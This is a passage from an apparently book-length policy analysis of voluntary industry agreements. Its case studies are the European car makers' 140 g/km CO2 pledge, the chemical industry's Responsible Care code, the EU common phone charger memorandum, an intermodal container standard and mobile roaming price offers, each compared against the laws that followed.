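In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers later promised to reach the same level by 2009. Like the PVC makers, ACEA had committed to a number and a date, and progress reports came out every year. ACEA still missed the target by 12 grams, and the EU replaced the promise with a law.

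### How the Commission got its promise

In 1996 the EU's environment ministers called for new cars to average 120 grams by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest, and asked the Commission to negotiate with the industry. Milor (2025) describes the talks in *Beyond Voluntary*, using the archives of ACEA and of PSA, the French maker of Peugeot and Citroën. ACEA was reluctant to volunteer, and in 1997 it offered 155 grams by 2005, a cut of 9.5 per cent, which the Commission rejected as business as usual. The offer was also weaker than it looked, because ACEA had used an old test. The test that had just come into force gave readings about 9 per cent higher, so 155 grams on the old test was equivalent to 169 on the new one.

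The threat of a law then became much more specific. Ministers set a deadline of March 1998. At a workshop in Strasbourg that February, the Commission showed manufacturers its first ideas for a directive, which included financial penalties for models that used a lot of fuel and bans on selling them. The Commission also made clear that it would accept nothing above 140 grams. The manufacturers were more afraid of the European Parliament, which could tighten a directive and had talked of a 90-gram limit. Three weeks after the workshop, ACEA offered a target of 140 grams.

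Milor concludes that the Commission's industry department ran the negotiation and that the car lobby mostly followed. The department had told ACEA in 1996 that it would reconsider the 120-gram goal if firms could show it was unworkable, and an agreement kept the Parliament out. Her evidence comes from the industry's papers, which may overstate the pressure on the firms, and the public archives are still closed. But the change from the first offer to 140 grams is hard to explain without the threat.

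The Japanese and Korean associations, JAMA and KAMA, would have preferred to promise a 25 per cent cut. Their cars started from a higher average, so a cut of that size would have left them at about 147 and 148 grams. The Commission insisted on 140 and told them the alternative was a directive.

### A target with no shares

ACEA's members started with very different emissions. In 1995 Fiat's new cars averaged 169 grams per kilometre and Daimler-Benz's 227. A common target of 140 grams would require Fiat to cut by 17 per cent and Daimler-Benz by 38. A uniform cut of 25 per cent would let Daimler-Benz stop at 170 grams but require Fiat to reach 127. French manufacturers, who mostly made small cars, wanted the target in grams, and the German association wanted a percentage.

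The chief executives had secretly agreed on what each company would contribute to the 1997 offer. They could not agree on a similar division for the 140-gram target, because the makers of smaller cars refused to go below 140 to make up for larger cars. The Commission's competition department had also said that dividing up the target would be illegal. Facing the threat of a directive, the firms left the question open. According to Milor, the companies had no individual commitments, though outsiders tended to assume that a secret division existed. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* complained that the public did not know each company's commitment.

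The European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) contains the text of the pledge. Eleven manufacturers agreed to "make every endeavour to contribute" to ACEA's goals. Official monitoring reports would not include individual companies' results, on the grounds that publishing them could distort competition. ACEA estimated 165 to 170 grams for 2003 but said this was not a commitment of any sort. It also listed assumptions, such as good enough fuel and equivalent efforts by foreign rivals. The assumption about rivals resembles a competitor clause, although the Commission noted that ACEA had not made its pledge conditional on the Japanese and Korean agreements.

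The threat of legislation remained after the pledge was signed. In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission said it intended to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, judged mainly by the 2003 estimate. It would not do so if it was satisfied that the failure was beyond ACEA's control.

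### When the industry fell behind

The averages below come from the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (2005) for 1995 to 1999 and from its *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) for later years. The steady path is a straight line from ACEA's 1995 average to its target.

| Year | ACEA (g/km) | Steady path | ACEA's gap | JAMA | KAMA |
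|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 185 | 185 | 0 | 196 | 197 |
| 1996 | 183 | 181.5 | 1.5 | 193 | 199 |
| 1997 | 180 | 178.1 | 1.9 | 188 | 203 |
| 1998 | 178 | 174.6 | 3.4 | 189 | 202 |
| 1999 | 174 | 171.2 | 2.8 | 187 | 194 |
| 2000 | 169.2 | 167.7 | 1.5 | 179.6 | 184.2 |
| 2001 | 167.0 | 164.2 | 2.8 | 176.6 | 185.5 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | 160.8 | 3.6 | 173.7 | 183.5 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 172.0 | 178.7 |
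| 2004 | 160.7 | 153.8 | 6.9 | 169.7 | 167.5 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | 150.4 | 9.6 | 166.2 | 166.6 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | 146.9 | 12.8 | 161.4 | 164.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | 143.5 | 13.5 | 159.5 | 161.1 |
| 2008 | 152.3 | 140.0 | 12.3 | 153.7 | 151.5 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | – | – | 142.6 | 141.8 |

(The two series do not join neatly. For 2000, the older one has JAMA at 183 and KAMA at 191.)

ACEA stayed close to the path towards its target until about 2001 and then fell behind. It had predicted that progress would start slowly and speed up, but progress slowed instead. Between 2004 and 2006, its average emissions fell by only one gram per kilometre. Meeting the target would have taken cuts of about 2 per cent a year from the beginning. Using data through 2004, the European Commission (2006) put the required rate at 3.3 per cent a year, and by the end of 2006 it was more than 6 per cent.

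The European, Japanese and Korean makers were almost level in 2008. The Japanese and Korean makers had one more year, in which the financial crisis changed what people bought, and they came within 3 grams of their target. Their closer result is therefore weak evidence that they were more reliable than the Europeans.

The 2003 estimate was meant to give early warning, but it was far too loose. Steady progress would have put ACEA at 157 grams that year, while the estimate allowed 165 to 170, a range ACEA had already reached in 2000. ACEA and the European Commission could therefore conclude in a joint review that ACEA had met all its obligations just as it was falling behind. The Commission's *Monitoring of ACEA's Commitment on CO2 Emission Reductions from Passenger Cars* (2005) records that ACEA no longer wished to confirm the concluding statement of earlier reports, which suggested that it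 might miss its target.

Officials expected the car makers to miss the target. In Just Auto's *Cars won't make 08 CO2 goal*, an anonymous EU source predicted an average of 145 to 148 grams in 2008 and added that it was "politically incorrect to say it". The actual average was higher.

### Diesel, taxes and heavier cars

ACEA's average fell by 2.3 grams a year from 1995 to 1998, before the pledge could have had much effect, and by 2.6 grams a year over the next ten years. German and French manufacturers had already made national pledges, so the early years are an imperfect baseline. Still, apart from a faster decline up to 2000, it is hard to see a break in the trend.

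Some of the fall came from a switch to diesel cars, which emit less carbon dioxide per kilometre. Diesel's share of ACEA's sales rose from 24 per cent in 1995 to 52 per cent in 2004. If the share had stayed at its 1995 level, ACEA's 2003 average would have been about 167 grams instead of 163, so by this rough calculation the switch accounts for 4 of the 22 grams saved by then. The true figure may be higher, because the average diesel car was over 200 kilograms heavier than the average petrol car, and replacing a petrol car with a diesel of the same size saves more than the difference between the two averages.

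Diesel was part of the plan, though, so its effect can't simply be subtracted from the pledge's results. ACEA had said it would aim to fit efficient direct-injection engines, petrol and diesel, in up to 90 per cent of new cars. The European Commission (2006) thought that tax incentives for diesel fuel in most member states had probably also raised diesel's share.

Other taxes and fuel prices seem to have mattered less. The German Aerospace Centre, working for the Commission, found that fuel prices, annual car taxes and income per head had no significant effect on ACEA's average emissions. The joint review attributed almost all of the reduction up to 2003 to better technology. Manufacturers also had commercial reasons to build better engines, so this does not show that the pledge caused the reduction.

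Cars also became heavier and more powerful, which worked against the cuts in emissions. According to the impact assessment for the European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007), the average ACEA car had gained 15 per cent in mass and 28 per cent in power since 1995. Car prices had risen by less than inflation, so buyers were getting heavier, more powerful cars for less money in real terms. Manufacturers used part of the improvement in their engines to move the extra weight.

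### The industry's explanation

ACEA argued that other rules made its pledge harder to meet. Safety equipment adds weight, and limits on exhaust pollutants can make an engine less efficient. It also complained about a weak economy after 2001, thin profit margins and too little low-sulphur fuel.

The joint review does not support this explanation for the years up to 2003. ACEA and the Commission agreed that conditions had not prevented ACEA from meeting its commitment, and the Commission pointed out that no new EU regulation affecting carbon dioxide had taken effect in the period. The review can't show whether the explanation holds for later years, when most of the shortfall built up and stricter pollution limits came in. But ACEA knew about those limits when it signed, and in the 1997 talks it had argued for a weaker target because of the burden of other rules.

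Consumer demand is a better excuse, but only a partial one. JAMA stressed that changes in what buyers wanted made reductions hard to plan, and people did buy bigger cars. But manufacturers were encouraging that demand. The impact assessment cites British and German surveys in which the cars they advertised emitted much more, on average, than the cars people bought.

Governments also failed to do their part. The Commission had counted on fuel-economy labels and car taxes to cut the average from 140 to 120 grams, and neither had much effect. That helps explain why the EU missed 120 grams, but ACEA had said it could reach 140 without additional tax measures.

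### Why few firms and good data were not enough

ACEA's members sold about 84 per cent of new cars in the EU in 2003, and JAMA and KAMA covered most of the rest. From 2002, member states supplied the official figures, which differed from the industry's by only about 1 per cent. Anyone who read the annual reports could see the gap between emissions and the pledged target.

No individual firm was responsible for meeting the target. If a firm with a tenth of ACEA's sales cut its own average by 10 grams, it would pay the whole cost but lower ACEA's average by only 1 gram, so each firm had a strong incentive to free-ride. In terms of the keep-or-break rule, a breach by the industry was certain to be noticed, but no single firm could be found in breach because the pledge didn't define what each firm had to do.

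When critics singled out individual manufacturers, ACEA's spokesman told Just Auto that progress should be assessed for the industry as a whole. Curtis, in *For once, some good news about car makers and CO2*, presented the campaigners' argument that brands were hiding behind averages and faced no punishment for failure. Publishing each brand's results might have helped, but without individual targets it would still have been unclear which firms were falling short, because a rise in emissions at Fiat and a fall at Daimler-Benz could both have been consistent with the pledge.

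The European Commission was slow to renew the threat of a law. PSA's internal papers show that after signing, the company believed draft legislation was ready and could pass quickly. It had some reason to, because in 2003 the EU replaced a similar agreement on pedestrian safety with a directive after only two years. On carbon dioxide, however, the Commission spent the middle of the decade calling for greater efforts and insisting that 140 grams was achievable. It did not announce legislation until February 2007, when it wrote that the voluntary agreement "did not succeed". The law passed in April 2009, and its fines applied from 2012, fourteen years after ACEA made its promise. In Glachant's model, firms discount a punishment this distant.

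### Regulation 443/2009

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gave every manufacturer its own target, which rose with the weight of its cars. The targets were set so that all new cars together would average 130 grams. This addressed the old dispute between makers of large and small cars but weakened the incentive to build lighter ones. The rules covered 65 per cent of each firm's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015.

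Until 2018, a manufacturer over its target owed €5 per car for the first excess gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. A manufacturer that sold a million cars in 2015 and was 5 grams over would owe €235 million. From 2019 every excess gram cost €95 per car, so the same excess would cost €475 million. The Commission also had to publish each manufacturer's target and result every year, which the 1998 pledge had ruled out.

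Manufacturers could still share the burden openly by forming a pool to meet a joint target, provided they named one company to pay any fine. Small firms could apply for easier targets.

Emissions began to fall faster even before the law took effect. The average for all new cars in the EU fell by 1.8 grams a year between 2000 and 2006. After the Commission announced in early 2007 that it would legislate, the average fell by 3.9 grams a year up to 2008, and then by 7.9 grams in 2009. Much of the 2009 fall was due to the financial crisis and to government schemes that paid people to scrap old cars. The 2008 fall is better evidence of the faster pace. According to a European Parliament summary, it was the largest in relative terms since monitoring began, and there had been no substantial shift to smaller cars.

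Part of this improvement may have been a delayed effect of the pledge rather than a response to the coming law. New models take years to develop, so some of the cars that brought the average down in 2008 were probably designed while the pledge was still in force. The law was also fairly lenient at first. The cleanest 65 per cent of cars sold in 2009 already averaged less than 130 grams, so the industry as a whole had met the 2012 requirement three years early, though individual firms may not have. The full target for 2015 was only 10 grams below what ACEA had promised for 2008.

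A law with fines still depends on honest measurement. The European Environment Agency's *Monitoring CO2 emissions from new passenger cars and vans in 2014* includes a warning that Volkswagen had admitted publishing incorrect carbon dioxide figures for some models. Manufacturers also continue to bargain over the terms. The Commission has proposed letting them average their results over 2030 to 2032 instead of meeting a target each year, though each manufacturer would still be responsible for its own cars. ACEA's *Amendment* seeks a five-year period, from 2028 to 2032.

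## Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code

The car makers shared one target, which no single firm had a duty to meet. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, sign up individually, but the code sets no figure that any of them must reach. It is also unusually well studied. The PVC, paper and car agreements covered almost whole industries, which left nobody to compare the signatories with. Many American chemical firms never joined Responsible Care, and the law requires their plants to report toxic releases just as members' plants do, so researchers can compare the two groups.

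### From Canada to the United States

In the early 1980s Dow Canada polled people at different distances from its plants. Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those further away judged it by the industry as a whole. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces the code to this finding, which meant that a careful company gained little from its own record if other firms' accidents could ruin its reputation.

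The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association adopted a nonbinding one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. Several members balked at signing, partly because their lawyers feared a judge might use it as a standard after an accident. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a poll found that the Canadian public widely distrusted the industry. That year the association made the statement a condition of membership.

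The industry also hoped to head off regulation. Canada's government was reviewing its law on toxic substances, and chemical executives had seen the number of rules grow in the United States. This threat was more general than the draft directive that frightened the car makers, and fear for the industry's reputation seems to have mattered at least as much.

Britain's Chemical Industries Association adopted the code in 1989 and later made it compulsory for members, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000). The American association, now the American Chemistry Council, followed in October 1989, after a decade in which the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 to 14 per cent. By 2000 the industry had versions of the code in 45 countries, some much stricter than others.

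### A code about procedures

The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes of practice, on emergency planning, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health, distribution and product stewardship (looking after a chemical once it has left the factory). The codes listed more than 100 practices, almost all of which concerned what a firm should organise. Firms set their own targets for results. For example, members had to achieve "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases, but King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices.

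Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. *Industry Codes of Practice* (Nash, 2002) describes weak follow-up. At first there was no deadline, and only a consultant who compiled the totals saw individual firms' answers. From 1996 the association gave a committee of its board the names of firms that were lagging, and staff and board members urged them to do more. Some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure, but the association said it had never expelled anyone. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law partly explains this, since it often restricts the penalties that rivals may impose on each other.

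In the mid-1990s the association added an optional check, in which a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, reviewed a company's procedures. About half of the members had been through one by July 2000. The company owned the report and decided who could read it.

Canada's association went further, requiring outside verification from 1994 and asking one firm to leave for neglecting its duties to consult the public. Membership still did not guarantee good conduct. In 1995 Tioxide, a member, received the largest penalty a court had ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws.

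King and Lenox contrast the American code with self-regulation in nuclear power, where the industry's own institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, and they competed less. The chemical association's members, around 180 of them, made most of the industry's output by volume, but well over a thousand firms were outside the association. A few giants such as Dow and DuPont had enough at stake in the industry's reputation to act whatever the others did, while small members were much more tempted to free-ride.

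### How a code can attract the wrong firms

A code without checks is vulnerable to adverse selection. Firms with bad records have the most reason to join, since a badge of good conduct is worth most to the firms that campaigners, courts and regulators are more likely to pursue. The invented numbers below illustrate the effect.

Suppose the badge is worth 10 to a dirty firm and 4 to a clean one. Following the code would cost the dirty firm 12 and the clean firm 3, while filling in the forms without changing anything would cost either firm 1. If an inspector checks the work, the clean firm joins and gains 1, while the dirty firm stays out because it would lose 2. If nobody checks, both can join just by filling in the forms. The dirty firm then gains 9, and the clean firm has no reason to do any extra work either.

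Outsiders can't tell which of two firms with the same badge is clean. Once they realise this, the badge loses value. If it becomes worth less than 1 to the clean firm, that firm leaves, and the average member gets dirtier still. Economists call this the "market for lemons", after the used-car market, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay the full price of a good one. Moral hazard is also a risk, because the badge reduces the pressure on members.

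King and Lenox found that American members polluted more than other firms in 1990, after allowing for the size of their plants and what they made. Members were also larger, better known and more concentrated in dirty branches of the industry. But this is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it looks. Joining the trade association meant joining the code, and most of these firms had joined the association before the code existed, so they had not joined to be associated with the code. The sector had about 126 member firms in 1988 by one count and 130 in 1990 by another.

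Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test of the theory. They also tended to be dirtier than firms that stayed out, but so did those that left. King and Lenox saw no rush of dirty firms to join or of clean firms to leave. The code let poor performers keep a respectable label, but the downward spiral the theory predicts did not happen, at least in those years.

### Members and non-members compared

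King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that plants above a certain size must report. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

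On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members after 1990. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting, unobserved differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This stricter method estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period.

They also compared the years before and after the code began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by less than 2. This difference did survive the stricter method, although it rests on only three years of data from before the code. King and Lenox also raise an explanation more favorable to the code, which is that it may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it and pushed those firms to improve. If so, comparing the two groups would treat one of the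 code's benefits as evidence against it.

These results are still hard to interpret because firms choose whether to join. Firms that struggle to cut pollution may join to get help, so slow progress may have caused their membership rather than resulted from it. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to address this by using factors that make a firm more likely to join without directly changing what a particular plant emits. One factor was conditions at the firm's other plants. If Dow comes under local pressure in New Jersey, for instance, it may see more reason to be in the programme, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member's plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Another was whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code began.

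The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It finds that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimate is equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress and does not imply that members' emissions rose.

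An earlier draft gives reasons to be careful with that number. It covered 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect, with a plausible range from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. In its raw data, members' air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. The unfavourable finding therefore depends on the statistical adjustment, which assumes that a firm doesn't carry cleaner methods from one of its plants to another. The draft's tests did not contradict that assumption, but it is a strong one to make about a company like Dow.

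The two pairs of researchers used different methods, and neither found any sign that the code reduced members' toxic releases compared with those of other firms. A large direct benefit is therefore unlikely. Joining may even have made firms pollute more, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

All of these data are American. European associations run their own versions of the code under different laws, so any effect could well differ in size there. Canada's figures look better. Members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell 63 per cent between 1992 and 1999 while output grew. But Moffet and colleagues had no comparison group of non-members, and they note that legal limits, compulsory reporting and a government programme contributed to the fall.

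### Accidents, neighbours and distributors

The best evidence for the programme concerns accidents, which prompted the industry to write the code. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 American plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3 per cent. A second method, which pairs members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100, though even that would save an estimated $180 million a year. Both methods found a reduction, but the estimates are too far apart to establish its size.

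The same code could plausibly have worked for accidents and failed for emissions. An explosion destroys the plant and makes the news, so a company has its own reasons to prevent one and cannot easily hide it. A slow solvent leak costs the firm little, and few people outside would notice if it continued. Both m and q in the keep-or-break rule are therefore higher for accidents than for emissions.

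Emissions data also don't show how members treat their neighbours and business partners. Nash reports a study of 16 mid-sized members whose commitment varied widely. Some firms just wrote down what they already did, while others reorganised around the code. But nearly all had involved their employees more in local community relations, and all 16 had begun auditing the safety of the companies that carried their chemicals. A handful had dropped distributors that fell short.

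That pressure led the distributors' association to write a stricter code, with compulsory inspections by an outside firm. The association expelled nine companies that refused the inspections. A manufacturer can discipline a distributor by taking its business elsewhere, which it cannot do to a fellow member of its trade association.

### What the outside certifiers check

Some industry leaders had already said publicly that the programme was disappointing by the time King and Lenox published their results. In 2002 the American association announced that every member would need certification by independent auditors. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal report that says his and Lenox's research played a direct role in improving the programme.

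*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the new system, which started in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits and must repeat them every three years. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. They certify its management system, meaning its procedures for setting goals, assigning responsibility and checking progress. They don't certify a level of emissions, so a plant that pollutes heavily can still pass.

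The audited company almost certainly pays for the audit. *Sector Specific Scheme Requirements RC 14001 RCMS*, a set of certification rules, calls the company the "client" and lets it decline the check-up audits between certifications. A company that declines them receives a statement that it conformed on a single date. A national accreditation board, ANAB, must approve the auditors, but its *RCMS Approval Program and Audit Service Providers* says the board works under an agreement with the trade association and applies the association's requirements. This is more independent than self-assessment, but the industry still sets the requirements and its members choose their auditors. The same question about independence applies to the auditors promised in the White House accord of September 2026.

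Certification seems to have made little difference. In the final version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other plants. They found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, ran a similar comparison for 1,136 plants and found no significant change in the probability or severity of accidents.

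These results don't prove that outside checks are useless. Members knew from 2002 that certification was coming and may have prepared before 2005, which would shrink the measured change. Government rules also covered 75 per cent of the code's activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, which left less for certifiers to add. Vidovic and colleagues report that two of the most systematic studies of ISO 14001, the international standard on which the industry modelled its certification, found that certified plants cut pollution more than others. However, plants choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, so it may appeal to firms that already intend to improve, whereas Responsible Care required every member to be certified.

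## Mobile phone chargers and roaming prices

Anyone can check a phone maker's choice of charging socket by looking at the phone, whereas few outsiders ever see the procedures that the chemical code's auditors check. In 2009 the European Commission threatened phone makers with legislation, and within months they agreed on a common charger. In the same period the Commission was also pressing mobile networks to charge less for calls, texts and data abroad. The networks offered some cuts, but the EU still passed two laws.

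### The charger agreement of 2009

About 30 types of phone charger were on the EU market in early 2009, and people who changed phones usually had to change chargers too. Günter Verheugen, the EU's industry commissioner, told a German broadcaster that the Commission would legislate if phone makers could not agree on a standard. Only days later, the industry announced a plan for one, according to the legal news site Out-Law. In March, the Commission told the makers to adopt a common charger or face a law, according to EUbusiness' *A common European mobile phone charger* (2011).

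On 29 June ten companies, including Nokia, Samsung and Apple, presented a memorandum of understanding. Agence Europe's *Commission welcomes mobile phone makers commitment to provide common charger* (2009) puts their market share at 90 per cent and reports that Verheugen dropped his plan to legislate. Four more companies signed later. The memorandum was not legally binding. The signatories promised that phones able to exchange data with a computer would work with a micro-USB charger. Verheugen expected the first compatible phones in 2010, but the industry had to wait for new technical standards, and the agreement took effect in 2011.

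Phone makers then complied quickly. In 2011, 80 per cent of the data-enabled phones on the market met the terms, and by 2013 the figure was 99 per cent. Makers that had never signed also switched to micro-USB. These figures appear in DIGITALEUROPE's *Study on the Common Charger 2.0* (2019), which two industry associations paid for, but they come from an earlier study. The European Commission's own documents also describe the agreement as a success. Its internal note *common charger* (2020) says the number of charger types fell from more than 30 to two. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2021) says three, apparently because it counts micro-USB and its successor, USB-C, separately.

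The remaining type belonged to Apple. The memorandum let a manufacturer keep its own socket if it made an adaptor available, so the iPhone counted as compliant. In September 2012, while the memorandum was in force, Apple replaced the 30-pin connector it had used in 2009 with Lightning, another connector of its own. The 99 per cent therefore measures compliance with the memorandum's terms, and many of those phones still needed an adaptor to use the common charger.

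No public record shows whether Apple would have signed without this exception, but it had commercial reasons to refuse. The European Commission notes that cables and accessories for proprietary connectors sell for more, and that customers who own several may hesitate to change brands. Because of the exception, every large maker could sign, and the other makers could standardise without waiting for Apple.

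The agreement did much less to reduce waste. The Commission had hoped that people would reuse their old chargers and buy phones without new ones, but for years only a handful of companies sold phones that way. The industry's study found that 76 per cent of consumers still wanted a charger in the box. By October 2020 Apple, Samsung and others had begun to leave chargers out of some new models, which no law required but which also saved them the cost of the charger.

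### How the agreement lapsed

The companies extended the memorandum twice, and it expired in 2014. That year the EU adopted a directive on radio equipment that let the Commission make rules on common chargers but did not clearly allow it to impose a single connector. The industry therefore still faced a vague threat of regulation, and it took four years to produce a new offer.

Under the March 2018 offer, new smartphones would be chargeable through USB-C within three years. But the cable needed a USB-C plug only at the charger end and could have the maker's own plug at the phone end, so an iPhone with a Lightning socket would have complied, this time without an adaptor. The offer also left out tablets and other devices. The Commission refused to endorse it, and several members of the European Parliament complained that "vetoes of strong market players" had shaped the result.

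The industry's study defended the offer, arguing that most phones were moving to USB-C anyway, a law would freeze the technology, and few people had a serious problem. In its survey of 6,120 people in 12 countries, only 10 per cent had been stuck six or more times in the past year because the only charger within reach had the wrong connector, but 42 per cent had been stuck at least once. The Commission's survey found that 84 per cent had had some problem with a charger in two years, but it counted complaints such as having too many chargers at home. Each survey used a measure that suited its sponsor. The forecast about USB-C was reasonable for every large maker except Apple, and about a fifth of smartphones still had a proprietary connector in 2021.

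The EU passed its directive in November 2022, eight years after the memorandum expired. According to the European Commission's *market developments, market fragmentation and technological progress of wired charging* (2026), phones, tablets and many other devices have needed a USB-C socket since 28 December 2024, and laptops since 28 April 2026. Makers must also offer these devices without a charger. The Commission is now considering whether to add smartwatches, drones and virtual reality headsets, arguing that uptake would otherwise depend on manufacturers' goodwill. Voluntary uptake has varied by product. In 2023, 65 per cent of the drones the Commission examined already had a USB-C socket, compared with 6 per cent of wearable devices, whose small size makes the socket harder to fit.

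### A freight standard that failed under threat

The charger agreement fits the usual theory that firms regulate themselves in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning under the threat of legislation. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes a European case in which the Commission's threat seems to have hindered self-regulation instead. The case concerned containers for intermodal transport, which is freight that travels by more than one of road, rail, barge and ship.

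The standard international shipping container is a poor fit for the pallets that European factories use. European hauliers, railways and shipping lines had therefore developed their own containers, which were often incompatible. In the mid-1990s, companies that combined road and rail transport began work on a common design in a committee of CEN, the European standards body. By May 1997 they had reached a preliminary agreement on a container that cranes could lift and stack and that would hold up to 33 pallets, compared with 25 for the comparable international one.

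In 2003 the Commission proposed to recognise this design as an official European standard. Companies could still use other containers, but the Commission hinted at further laws to promote the new one and refused to say what they would contain. Rumours spread about tax breaks, conditions on EU funding and a deadline for withdrawing older containers. The industry took the threat seriously because the Commission's transport department had a reputation for imposing rules. Formal public control was also strong, because the EU's member states and Parliament would set the requirements the standard had to meet.

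Companies that had ignored the committee now had a reason to get involved. Barge operators objected that the wider containers would fit three abreast instead of four, which would reduce their capacity by a quarter. Deep-sea shipping lines wanted a container that fitted the frames inside their ships. The committee lost its consensus, and CEN never held a vote. Opponents also lobbied in Brussels. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. Parliament supported it but narrowed the container so much that it could no longer carry pallets efficiently. The Commission withdrew the proposal in March 2008.

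Meyer gives two reasons for the failure. Theories of the shadow of hierarchy tend to assume that firms want above all to avoid a law, but the road and rail companies might have welcomed one that favoured their own container. The theories also overlook how much self-regulation can depend on keeping the group small. Like-minded companies had been able to agree because those with other interests stayed away. The threat of legislation raised the stakes and drew the other companies in, and the legislative procedure gave them more opportunities to block the standard.

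This contradicts two of Héritier and Eckert's hypotheses, that a legislative threat prompts self-regulation and that stricter public control improves it. Meyer concludes that a threat is neither sufficient nor necessary. The case supports the claim that a threat is not sufficient. It is weaker evidence that a threat is not necessary, because the companies had not completed the standard without one either. Six years after the preliminary agreement, it was still not a formal standard. Barge operators and shipping lines might have rejected the container anyway once they had to decide whether to adapt their equipment to it, in which case the threat only made the conflict happen sooner.

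The keep-or-break rule also needs adjusting for this case, because it assumes that a firm makes a law less likely by keeping its promise. A barge operator could reasonably expect an industry agreement on a container to make a law more likely, since the Commission would then have had a finished design to make compulsory. The operator's best way to avoid the law was therefore to stop the agreement.

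### Roaming offers before the 2007 law

Roaming means using a mobile phone on a foreign network. The foreign network charges the customer's own operator a wholesale price, and the operator charges the customer a retail price. In 2006 the average retail price of a call was €1.15 a minute, more than five times what it cost to provide the wholesale service, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment of Policy Options in Relation to a Commission Proposal* (2006). Roaming brought in about €8.5 billion a year, or 5.7 per cent of the mobile industry's revenue.

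Earlier calls for self-regulation had achieved little. Operators became more willing to cut prices when the Commission began consulting on a law. Tech Monitor reports that Vodafone and T-Mobile announced cuts four days before a consultation closed, and that Vodafone promised to lower its European roaming prices by 40 per cent by April 2007. In its response to the consultation, the European Regulators Group, a body of national regulators, called such cuts encouraging but insufficient (ERG 2006).

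On 1 June 2006 T-Mobile (2006) announced a joint offer by six operators with almost 200 million customers between them. They would cap the average wholesale price they charged each other at 45 cents a minute from October 2006 and 36 cents a year later, about half the going rate. They also promised to pass the savings on to customers and have an independent body audit their retail prices. Vodafone did not join but made a similar wholesale offer. According to *roaming row rumbles on*, in the trade magazine Comms Business, the scheme had apparently headed off a cap on retail prices.

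Six weeks later the Commission proposed caps on both wholesale and retail prices. It said it had received no general industry proposal for self-regulation, which was true only because the offer did not cover the whole industry. It also doubted that operators could guarantee large price cuts when many of them denied there was a problem. Competition law was another obstacle, since it restricts price agreements between rivals.

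The EU adopted the law in June 2007. It capped the retail price at 49 cents a minute for making a call and 24 cents for receiving one, and the average wholesale price at 30 cents. The wholesale cap was only 6 cents below the price the six operators had offered for that autumn. The larger difference was that the law bound every operator and limited what customers paid.

The voluntary cuts were probably real. By the second quarter of 2007, just before the law took effect, the average retail price of making a call was 77 cents, about a third below the 2006 average, though the two figures may not be fully comparable. Operators had a strong incentive to cut prices while legislators were still deciding. After the law passed, they mostly did little more than it required. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2008) reports that average prices were at or just below the retail cap in about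 two thirds of member states. Many operators also rounded calls up to whole minutes, which added about 24 per cent to a typical bill for calls made.

### The deadline of July 2008

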